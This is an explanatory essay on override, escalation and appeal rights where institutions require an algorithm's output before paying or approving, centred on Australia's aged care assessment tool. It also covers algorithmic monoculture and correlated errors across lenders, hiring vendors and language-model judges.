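# Override and Appeal When One Model's Output Is Required for Payment or Approval

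## What does it mean for a model's output to be required, and what is a right to override it?

Some institutions will not pay a claim, grant a loan, fund care or release a defendant until a computer model has produced a result about the person. The result may be a credit score, a risk rating, a level of need or a pass mark on building plans. A required output is a result that must exist, or must be favourable, before the institution pays, approves or acts. The affected person is the borrower, patient, defendant or applicant whom the result describes.

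A professional, such as an underwriter, doctor, judge or care assessor, usually stands between the model and the affected person. Institutions differ greatly in what they let professionals do when they think the model has got a case wrong. Some grant an override, which lets the professional replace the model's result on their own authority before the decision takes effect. Others let the professional correct a form or write to a superior, or offer nothing until the affected person complains. People often use one name for all these arrangements, although they fix different mistakes.

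### How strong the requirement is

The weakest kind of requirement obliges someone to consult the model but leaves the decision to them. US lenders must run nearly every mortgage insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) through a scorecard, but the Department of Housing and Urban Development's rules in *TOTAL Scorecard* bar them from accepting or denying a loan solely on the scorecard's assessment.

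A stronger version makes the model's result the default, which stands unless somebody gives reasons against it. In New Jersey, an officer prepares a Public Safety Assessment of an arrested defendant, with a recommendation for or against release before trial. The judge decides, but the Revised Statutes of New Jersey (2021) require a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation to explain why in the order.

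In its strongest form, a requirement makes the model's output binding. According to *What are human assessors good for* in The Medical Republic, a Senate inquiry heard that Australian assessors cannot override the tool that classifies older people for home care funding.

Even when the rules let a person override a model's output, that person may never do so. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this bias leads people to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to act on incorrect advice. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. It is hard to measure because someone who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with AI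 in pathology, favours a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, which counts the cases in which a person first judged correctly, then saw a wrong output and switched to it. Where that happens often, a model that people are only required to consult has nearly the same effect as one whose output they must follow.

Permits and licences supply few examples of required AI outputs. Austin's check of building plans is optional for applicants, according to the City of Austin's *Residential Plan Review Pre-Check Tool*. In Kingston, Ontario, staff run a similar check themselves and still decide every application, according to the City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes*. But under a rule that took effect on 1 September 2026, Honolulu rejects applications for new houses, duplexes, additions and accessory dwellings if the applicant has not first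 run the plans through software called CivCheck, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*. The software scans the uploaded plans and flags errors, then scans them again after the applicant revises them. Plans that meet all its requirements get a watermark and an ID number, and the applicant needs both to apply.

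So the output is binding only at the first submission. The department's *Getting Started With CivCheck* states that the check applies only to that submission and does not replace the official review, and that passing it does not guarantee a permit. Applicants can attach comments for the city's reviewers, but the instructions don't specify whether a comment can allow a plan that failed the check to proceed.

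That gap matters for unusual buildings. Seattle tested the same software in 2025, and the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* compares its results with those of staff on 29 applications the staff had already screened. The software caught 48 of the 55 errors that its checks covered. It also required a topographic survey for four applications where staff had not. The rules normally called for a survey in all four cases, but staff had used their discretion to waive it. In one case, steep slopes outdoors triggered the requirement, but the whole project was inside an existing basement. If Seattle had required a perfect pass, those four applicants would have needed either a pointless survey or someone with the power to excuse them from it. The sample is small, but the city also warned that a 100% pass rule may frustrate people with "edge case" designs, and it recommended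 that the next trial be voluntary.

### One disagreement and five ways to resolve it

In an invented case, an assessor visits a man of 84 for a public programme that pays for help at home. The programme sets help in numbered levels, and higher levels provide more. The assessor fills in a questionnaire, and a model uses the answers to assign level 3. The assessor thinks the man needs level 5, for two reasons. First, the questionnaire wrongly records him as walking unaided, when he steadies himself on the furniture. Second, his wife, who gets up with him at night, is about to go into hospital, and the form has no box for this.

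Input correction means changing the data and running the model again, while the model still determines the result. If the assessor corrects the answer about walking, the level rises, perhaps to 4. But even a carefully completed form leaves out the wife's illness. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls such a fact "overruling evidence". A model reduces the grounds of a decision to a fixed set of features, and such evidence lies outside it. Seattle's basement is another example. With input correction, an assessor who is sure of level 5 may also be tempted to nudge the borderline answers until the model returns it, which gets the man his care on the basis of a false record. After months of criticism over the missing override, Australia's health department decided to let assessors reopen and amend their answers. Sector experts called the change a "workaround",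 according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

Correcting an input takes judgment too. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), a trial judge reconsidered one of the nine risk factors behind a defendant's scores and found that a charge did not meet the definition of a "pending charge". The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with him, but it thought he was wrong to treat two drug convictions as one because the defendant was sentenced for both on the same date.

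An override deals with both of the assessor's problems. The assessor enters level 5, perhaps with a note about the wife, and the man gets it. Nobody needs to find out which answer or weight in the model produced the 3. But the man's level now depends on the assessor's judgment, and the assessor may be mistaken, or more generous than the assessor in the next town. The override also leaves the model unchanged, so the next man with a sick wife starts from level 3 again.

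Some writers use "override" more loosely. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, calls for a "human override pathway" through which a patient or clinician can request that a human professional review the output before anyone acts on it. Such a pathway could well prevent harm, but a person who may only request a different result has no right to override the output.

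When the professional makes the request, the mechanism is escalation. A professional who disagrees with the output passes the case to someone who has the power to change the result. The assessor writes to a senior officer, who can weigh the wife's illness and, after reading many such letters, can treat similar cases alike. However, the senior officer has not met the man, and the letter takes up time for both the assessor and the officer. If the officer can only reopen the questionnaire, escalation amounts to input correction with a delay. Escalation also doesn't work when a decision is needed at short notice. For example, pilots have nobody to pass the case to when their collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

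The man, or someone acting for him, can appeal after the decision, and a different decision-maker hears the appeal. Unlike an override, an appeal can help him even if the assessor saw nothing wrong with level 3. How much it can fix depends on what the appeal body has the power to decide. If the law defines the correct level as whatever the model returns on true answers, the body can correct the answer about walking but must then leave the man at level 4. Appeals also come late, and they help only people who learn that something is wrong and have the strength to pursue it.

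The remaining possibility is an alternative route that does not use the model. The programme might send anyone who is about to lose their main carer to a nurse for a full assessment. FHA's scorecard has roughly this kind of route, since a loan rated "Refer" goes to a human underwriter. An alternative route helps whole classes of people whom the model's designers never had in mind, without each of them having to argue their case. But it needs a rule for who can use it. The man must still rely on the questionnaire if the rule excludes him, while a rule that admits everyone loses whatever speed or consistency the institution wanted from the model.

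### What an override right consists of

Two institutions can both promise that their staff may override the model but grant very different rights. The rights can differ in who holds them, whether they apply to approvals, denials or both, what grounds and paperwork they require, what personal risk the person overriding takes, and whether the model's result stands during a dispute.

The right to override may belong to the person who met the patient or to someone further removed from the case. In New Jersey, the judge at the hearing holds it. For certain air pollution permits in the United States, a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does. The agency's page *Air Quality Dispersion Modeling* lists the computer models that these permit programmes require for estimating how pollution spreads from a source, and only the regional office can approve a substitute.

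The direction of an override matters because errors in the two directions hurt different people. A one-directional override might let an assessor raise a level of care but never lower it. This protects patients from a harsh assessor, but a lenient one could still overspend the budget.

The grounds for an override can be so narrow that the right barely helps the person who most wants to use it. EPA (2024) allows an alternative to a preferred model on any one of three grounds: the alternative gives equivalent estimates, within 2 percent; it performs better for the case at hand when tested against measured air quality; or no preferred model exists. The first ground doesn't help an applicant who believes the preferred model is wrong, because it admits only models that give nearly the same answer. That applicant has to show better performance, with measurements and a statistical evaluation. A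 New Jersey judge has far more discretion, and may weigh the evidence, the circumstances of the offence and the defendant's history.

Overriding a model can also require paperwork. The EPA's regional office must consult a central body, the Model Clearinghouse, which records its agreement in a memorandum. New Jersey requires only written reasons, but it enforces that requirement. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the New Jersey Supreme Court sent a case back for an explanation because the trial court had departed from a recommendation to detain without writing down why. Written reasons let others check an override, but tired people will agree with the model more often if agreeing takes a click and disagreeing means writing a page.

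The rules rarely mention the personal risk of overriding a model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts an overseer's authority as real only if overriding does not harm their career in a workplace that measures how many cases each person closes. The risk of blame also discourages overriding, because an assessor who turns out to be wrong can point to the model only if they followed it.

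Finally, there has to be a rule for whose result applies during a dispute. The trial judge in *Mercedes* declined to detain the defendant, against two recommendations. The State appealed, and the Supreme Court stayed his release. The stay was still in force when the Court returned the case to the trial judge in May 2018, more than eight months after the detention hearing. The defendant had still not been released, even though the judge had used his power to depart from the recommendation. For the man of 84, the equivalent rule decides whether, during the months of a dispute, he gets level 3, level 5 or whatever help he had before.

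### The professional's right and the affected person's right

Override and appeal are separate, and an institution can grant one without the other. An override is a power the institution gives to the professional assessing the case. The patient cannot make the assessor use it, and the assessor may hold back for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as haste, automation bias or worry about a supervisor. An appeal is a claim the patient holds against the institution, and it covers the assessor's mistakes as well as the model's.

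The professional's discretion can even make the patient's challenge harder. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assumes full automation for simplicity, but explains that when a human has the final say, the affected person has to find out how that human used the model's recommendation. Proving that the recommendation was faulty may not be enough, because the human may have used discretion to correct for the fault. The man who shows that his level 3 came from a poor questionnaire may be told that a trained assessor looked at it and agreed.

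The two also need different information. An institution that wants to justify a model needs to know how it performs across a whole population, while the man needs information about his own case, which need not include an explanation of the model. Just knowing that the model was very uncertain about him would help him argue for overturning the result.

### Simple models raise the same problem

Many required outputs come from plain scorecards and lists of rules. HUD describes its scorecard as a "statistically derived algorithm". The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the aged care tool a "rules-based algorithm". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the health department said it knew of no AI in the assessments. CivCheck does use AI to read the plans, but then applies fixed checks to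 what it has read. Seattle's unwanted surveys came from an ordinary rule about slopes.

A rule that a clerk could apply by hand can produce a result as contestable as any from a neural network. The *Mercedes* judgment also dealt with Hassan Travis, who had no prior convictions and no record of missing court. His assessment scored him 1 out of 6, the lowest risk, on both of its scales, but it recommended against release because he was charged with first-degree robbery. The framework attached that recommendation to the charge regardless of the score.

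The quality of the model affects how often an override would be justified. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that institutions have most reason to hear overruling evidence when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the individual. A simple model is also easier to check, since an assessor can use the table of rules to find the answer that put the man one level lower. The institution's rules determine whether the assessor may then act on it.

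## What happened when Australia removed the override from aged care assessments?

Australia subsidises home care for older people through Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act. How much a person gets depends on the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a questionnaire whose answers feed an algorithm. Since the programme began, assessors have had to accept the level of ongoing help the algorithm returns, even when they think it is wrong. Eight months after the start, the Senate voted to restore their power to change it. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended a similar power.

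### From answers to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. According to The Medical Republic, officials told a Senate hearing that a complex case can take up to three hours and that about 24% of assessments happen by phone. When needed, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments in the tool.

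The algorithm then works through three layers, according to *Dot points on override*, a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing that became public under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can do, and the second covers how far existing help meets their needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. It consists of regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight. The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing help at home. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that a second algorithm assigns Support at Home applicants a priority category.

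Assessors can type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told the hearing that the notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. So if no question on the form covers the fact that a man's wife is about to go into hospital, a note about it may change how he spends his funding but not how much he gets.

An assessment delegate reviews the assessor's work and makes the formal decision. Senator David Pocock asked what a delegate was for if the delegate could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, answered that delegates check whether assessors have filled in the tool as their training requires. In her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. This check should catch a wrong answer about walking, but it covers only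 the inputs to the algorithm, not the result.

### An override that lasted until the eve of the launch

The department began building the tool in 2020, and early versions let people overrule it. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. Atkinson told the senators that the override was available throughout.

A much larger trial followed in April 2023. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 assessments of older Australians, and the department used the data to develop the classification system. In October 2025, officials prepared an answer to the question of how anyone could know the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgment, and it began with the 22,000 assessments.

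The consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report doesn't support so much confidence. Taylor Fry examined whether the data were fit for building a classification system, but did not review the modelling. It mainly had in mind a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024-25 without directly determining funding, and it advised that it would be prudent to run such systems for a period without affecting funding. It wrote that an important consideration in its opinion was the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision. Its review did not cover whether the system performed well enough to remove that human. It also urged the department not to rely solely on its opinions.

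The trial also collected little data on some measures. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for using them, which is reasonable, but it still leaves only a few hundred cases of each to learn from. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

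The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25, which it used to change the algorithm. Yet Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that senators heard at Senate estimates, the hearings where they question officials about spending, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. These accounts can both be true, because running old assessments through a formula shows what levels it produces but does not test what happens to people when nobody may override the result.

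In May 2025 the department's guide still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had buttons for overriding them, as HelloCare (2025) reported. The government had apparently already decided to remove the override by then, since officials told the Senate hearing that the decision dated from the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. Assessors learned of it very late. The department released version 8.1 of its assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, and telephoned assessment organisations to tell them what had changed.

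The new manual kept some overrides. Assessors could still depart from the tool to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or to recommend a residential home for someone who would not also receive ongoing support at home. They could not move a person from level 3 to level 4. The prepared answers also ruled out an exception for First Nations people. Assessors were instead to consider the culturally appropriate instruments within the tool. The override function stayed in the software and prompted anyone who used it for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

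Officials said the law left them no choice. Section 78 of the Act requires delegates to set levels using the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and section 81-10 of those rules lists the criteria for each level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing concluded that a delegate therefore could not approve any ongoing level other than the one those criteria set. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) objected that section 81-10 does not mention overriding. The senator sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would prevent overrides.

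The objection seems weak as a reading of the law, because a rule that fixes the criteria completely can exclude an override without mentioning it. The Ombudsman also found that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. The objection is much stronger as a complaint about scrutiny, because the rules removed a power that assessors expected to have, and a senator whose job was to examine the rules did not notice.

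### Equal treatment and individual need

The department mainly argues that the old discretion was unfair. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate hearing that people with similar clinical needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at level four, the previous scheme's highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. People had also accumulated $4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had more than they needed.

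Differences in local health are very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 25% and 60%. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also leave a package unspent because they can't find a provider. Still, the budget is limited, as the department has stressed, so a generous assessor in one town uses up money that could help someone in another.

However, the algorithm removes only some of this variation. It assigns the same level to the same answers, but two assessors who meet the same person can still answer the same question differently. If the formula gives too little weight to something important, it does so for everyone.

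In a letter to ministers on 1 April 2026, the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine warned that the assessment tool "insufficiently captures frailty", which it called the leading predictor of hospitalisation and death in older Australians. The society also thought the tool did not sufficiently recognise sensory impairment, missed early nutritional risks and failed to screen properly for elder abuse, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. The department could test the criticism about frailty by checking whether frail people receive lower levels than clinicians would give them.

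Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds technical objections to the algorithm. Experts estimated how much support people would need based on those people's assessment answers, so the algorithm reproduces expert opinion, and experts disagree. No study has established how accurately integrated assessments predict people's later service use or outcomes. The article also argues that the errors of the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them, but assessors rarely need all 11 for one person, and independent errors can partly cancel out. The lack of outcome studies is more serious, because without them nobody can tell whether the algorithm's levels or the assessors' levels serve people better.

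Individual cases strongly favour the critics. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of results it considered wrong. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the partner of someone with a brain tumour says a reassessment moved the patient from level 3 of four under the old scheme to level 3 of eight under the new one. The partner expects that they will have to give up the physiotherapy that keeps the patient walking. The department could answer that the old level was too generous. One case cannot settle whether it was, but the assessor who saw the patient had no power to change the result.

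### What the review figures can tell

An older person who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. According to Liao, the department received 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. The monthly rate therefore rose roughly tenfold. Some of that rise may reflect a new programme and heavy publicity, but the tool very likely contributed too.

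By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. The outcomes of the other 65 are not in the published figures.

Only the first two groups clearly received a decision on the merits. The reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that changed, was about 59% among those 224 cases and about 22% among all 606 finalised requests. At the earlier Senate hearing, officials had reported that 24 out of 181 decisions changed, or 13%.

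A reversal rate of 59% is worrying, but it likely overstates how often the tool goes wrong, because people who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Defending the tool, Pugh told senators that only 0.5% of the 212,549 completed assessments had led to a review request. That figure is a poor measure of satisfaction, since many frail people will not know that they can object or will not have the energy to do it.

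The outcomes also mix different kinds of mistake. A reviewer may change a level because the assessor recorded something wrongly, even though the algorithm processed that data correctly. And if reviewers must apply the same criteria as delegates, they have to affirm any level that follows from accurate answers, however badly it suits the person. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions may therefore be the cases that critics complain about. To estimate an error rate, the department would need independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result.

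Officials could not tell the Senate hearing how often delegates had challenged an outcome. A working override would have given them a record of every disagreement and the reason for it.

### The attempts at repair

Liao reports that the government announced the first fix on 3 June 2026, a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. The route helps a group whose decline is fast and predictable, but it does nothing for people with other illnesses that progress as quickly.

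The next change, from 29 June, let delegates return an assessment for amendment before making the decision and see both the original result and the revised one, according to training materials described by The Medical Republic. Previously, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it, and a delegate who found an error after the decision had 42 days to request a correction. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, thought the change would create extra work and spare the department from admitting a problem. The change does allow real mistakes to be fixed before anyone loses months of care, but an honest assessor has nothing to amend if the original answers were right.

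The Senate went further on 2 July, when it passed a bill to restore the override, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against. Under the bill, a qualified assessor could overturn the result if they believed the tool had under-identified a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Assessors could therefore use the override to raise a person's help but not to cut it. This limit follows from the sponsors' view of the problem. In the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), one sponsor said the algorithm "is consistently underassessing care need and priority". The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to a backdated reassessment.

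Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the bill would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and lengthen waits for care by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. The cost estimate is also hard to reconcile with Rae's view that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people", because an override used only for those few could hardly cost billions. The estimate makes more sense if the government expects assessors to raise levels widely, as some seem to have done under the old scheme. That is a fair concern about an override that can only raise levels, but the government could have addressed it with limits or audits instead of ruling out the override.

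On the morning of the vote, Rae offered escalation instead. Delegates would send disputed cases to the System Governor (the health department secretary's title under the new Act), who could exercise discretion over the decision. The government said the route was meant for "outlier" cases and expects it to begin in January 2027.

Under the Senate's bill, the assessor who visited the 84-year-old man could enter level 5 directly. Under escalation, the assessor's opinion counts only if the delegate agrees to escalate the case and the System Governor, or whoever decides on the Governor's behalf, then agrees too.

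Escalation helps with the budget and with consistency, since one office sees all the hard cases, but the volume of cases is likely to be a problem. Pugh told senators that assessors were completing more than 40,000 assessments a month. If delegates escalated only 1% of them, the department would receive over 400 cases a month, and it had been finalising fewer than 90 reviews a month. Many people awaiting a review would already have waited for an assessment. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were in the assessment queue, with an average wait of 53.5 days, according to the ANAO, the national audit office. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the escalation route but wanted to know how people could appeal, how the system would handle changing circumstances, and what part independent advocates would play.

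### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, was more cautious, warning in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints could miss the central issue, the algorithm itself.

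In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman objected that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. The first was to provide a route to review and plain-language explanations, and to publish the rules and algorithms behind decisions. The second was to create an oversight body to check automated decisions.

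The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A department official had rejected that description in an email a year earlier, saying that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm. The official was right that regression equations are simple enough to inspect, but acknowledged in the same email that the rules did not specify the equations in the third layer, so outsiders could not inspect them there. On 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

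MND Australia's concern proved partly justified. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. It rejected part of the department's defence because the trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The finding of unreasonable administration rests on missing safeguards and poor explanations, so it would stand even if the algorithm turned out to be fairly accurate.

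The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates, who review the file, substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The Senate's bill would give a narrower power to assessors, covering only results that are too low. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to its escalation route.

The government has left the question of how the algorithms set funding levels and priorities to an independent review, which is due to report in the first half of 2027. It had already budgeted $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms. A Senate committee has been examining Support at Home since November 2025 and is due to report on 24 November 2026, according to Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* (2025). The override bill still has to pass the House of Representatives, where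 the government is blocking it, according to the petition.

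## What changes when every institution relies on the same model?

If the assessment tool places an older Australian too low, they have nowhere else to apply, because a single government programme funds the care. A borrower can usually try another bank, but that helps much less if the other bank uses the same model or one that makes similar mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

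### Five lenders and one sound applicant

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject the same sound applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use one model with the same cut-off, they all reject the same applicants, so 1 in 10 sound applicants can't get a loan from any of them. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a regulator who checked the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

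Lenders with separate models can fall anywhere in between. Suppose one in five sound applicants has an unusual file, perhaps from being self-employed or new to the country. Each lender rejects 40% of these applicants and 2.5% of the other sound applicants, which still averages 10%. Even if the lenders judge each file independently, all five now reject about 1 sound applicant in 490, and almost all of the sound applicants that all five reject have unusual files.

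| How the five lenders err | Correlation between two lenders' errors | Sound applicants whom all five reject |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One applicant in five is unusual; each lender rejects 40% of these and 2.5% of the rest | 0.25 | about 1 in 490 |
| One applicant in six is unusual; each lender rejects 60% of these and none of the rest | 0.56 | about 1 in 77 |
| All use one model | 1 | 1 in 10 |

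A correlation of 0 means the lenders' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err on the same people. The correlation alone doesn't determine the values in the last column, because different patterns of error can produce the same correlation.

### How alike the errors of different models are

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. This ratio is 1 for the independent lenders and 10,000 for the five that share a model. In experiments on credit and census data, models that shared training data generally had higher ratios than models trained on separate samples. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, and in the image tests the models trained from scratch failed the same people most.

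Commercial systems also tend to fail on the same inputs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three competing products on each of 11 datasets in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. On one set of spoken digits, the products had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misheard about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three misheard 12.9%. Across the datasets, products that improved fixed relatively few of the errors that all three shared, which made up 27% of the errors they could have fixed but only 10% of those they did fix.

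More recently, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

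Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The paper uses the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r) to calculate an effective number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. By this formula, these three judges count as about 1.4. The effective number measures how much averaging steadies the result, not how accurate a vote would be.

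Most outputs required for payment or approval come from scorecards and rules, so this evidence doesn't show how similar five lenders' models would be. But it does make it risky to assume that models from different suppliers make different mistakes.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. The vendor scored applicants on how they played online games, usually with a separate model for each position. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each person passed at least one. But people would have had to send 25 applications each for the share rejected everywhere to fall below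 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The data do not show whether the rejected people would have done the jobs well, so the repeated rejections were not necessarily errors.

### When a more accurate model leaves everyone worse off

A shared model can hurt the institutions too. Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse a hiring example in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms pick in random order, each takes the highest-ranked person still available, and candidates accept any offer.

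The result depends on two assumptions about rankings. The first is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different people first, the top person on either list is better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. A firm that picks second therefore does better with a new, independent ranking than by taking the runner-up from the list its rival just used. The second assumption is that the firm picking second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a strong candidate behind.

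Suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as human evaluators and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluators. Eventually, the algorithm becomes accurate enough to make up for the loss of an independent evaluation, and the firm does equally well either way. U(H) is the average value of a first pick by human evaluators, U(AH) is the average value of a human second pick after a rival has used the algorithm, and U(HH) is the average value of a human second pick after a rival has used humans. At the point where the firm does equally well either way, two firms that both use the algorithm get a combined U(H) + U(AH). If both used human evaluators, they would get U(H) + U(HH), which is more because the rival's ranking is less accurate. If the algorithm improves slightly further, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does,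 even though both would be better off if neither used it.

The theorem proves that such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy, but not that real algorithms fall in this range. A nearly perfect algorithm would outperform the humans even if both firms used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in a closely related setting and concludes that it is "not that bad". *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they use the shared score strategically instead of all pursuing the same top scorers. The theorem's result also depends on firms competing for scarce candidates. An agency that funds care does not compete for older people, so the main concern there is the harm to those it turns away.

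### Whether exclusion everywhere wrongs a person

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule at one lender does not, by itself, wrong the people it excludes. Suppose a fluke in its data leads a lender to refuse everyone whose phone number ends in 7. The lender would lose good customers, but it doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. A lender that refuses people because of their race does wrong them, but not because its rule is arbitrary. If every lender adopts the phone number rule, though, some people can never buy a home. Exclusion on that scale needs a better justification than a fluke in the data. Even an accurate rule may not be justified if its only benefit is the lenders' profit. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make lenders' rules less uniform, not just find the arbitrary ones.

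Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however the firms rank them. A candidate the first firm passes over can still get the next job, because the person it hired has left the pool. But they accept that this argument fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, since more people would then be hired under separate algorithms.

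That exception covers many required outputs. A lender that approves one borrower can usually approve another as well, and an older person's care level does not depend on the neighbours' scores. In these settings, the objection that someone has to lose does not seem strong enough to dismiss Creel and Hellman's argument.

### The case for one shared model

When institutions share a model, an applicant's result depends less on who decides the case. Australia's health department removed its override partly for this reason.

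Independent lenders also make more bad loans. If five lenders each accept 10% of the applicants who will default, a person who will default and applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one loan. With a shared model, the chance stays at 10%. Separate models also reward people who have the time to keep applying. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring and compared candidates who sent 30 applications with those who sent one. Those who sent 30 were about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people independently, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one language model.

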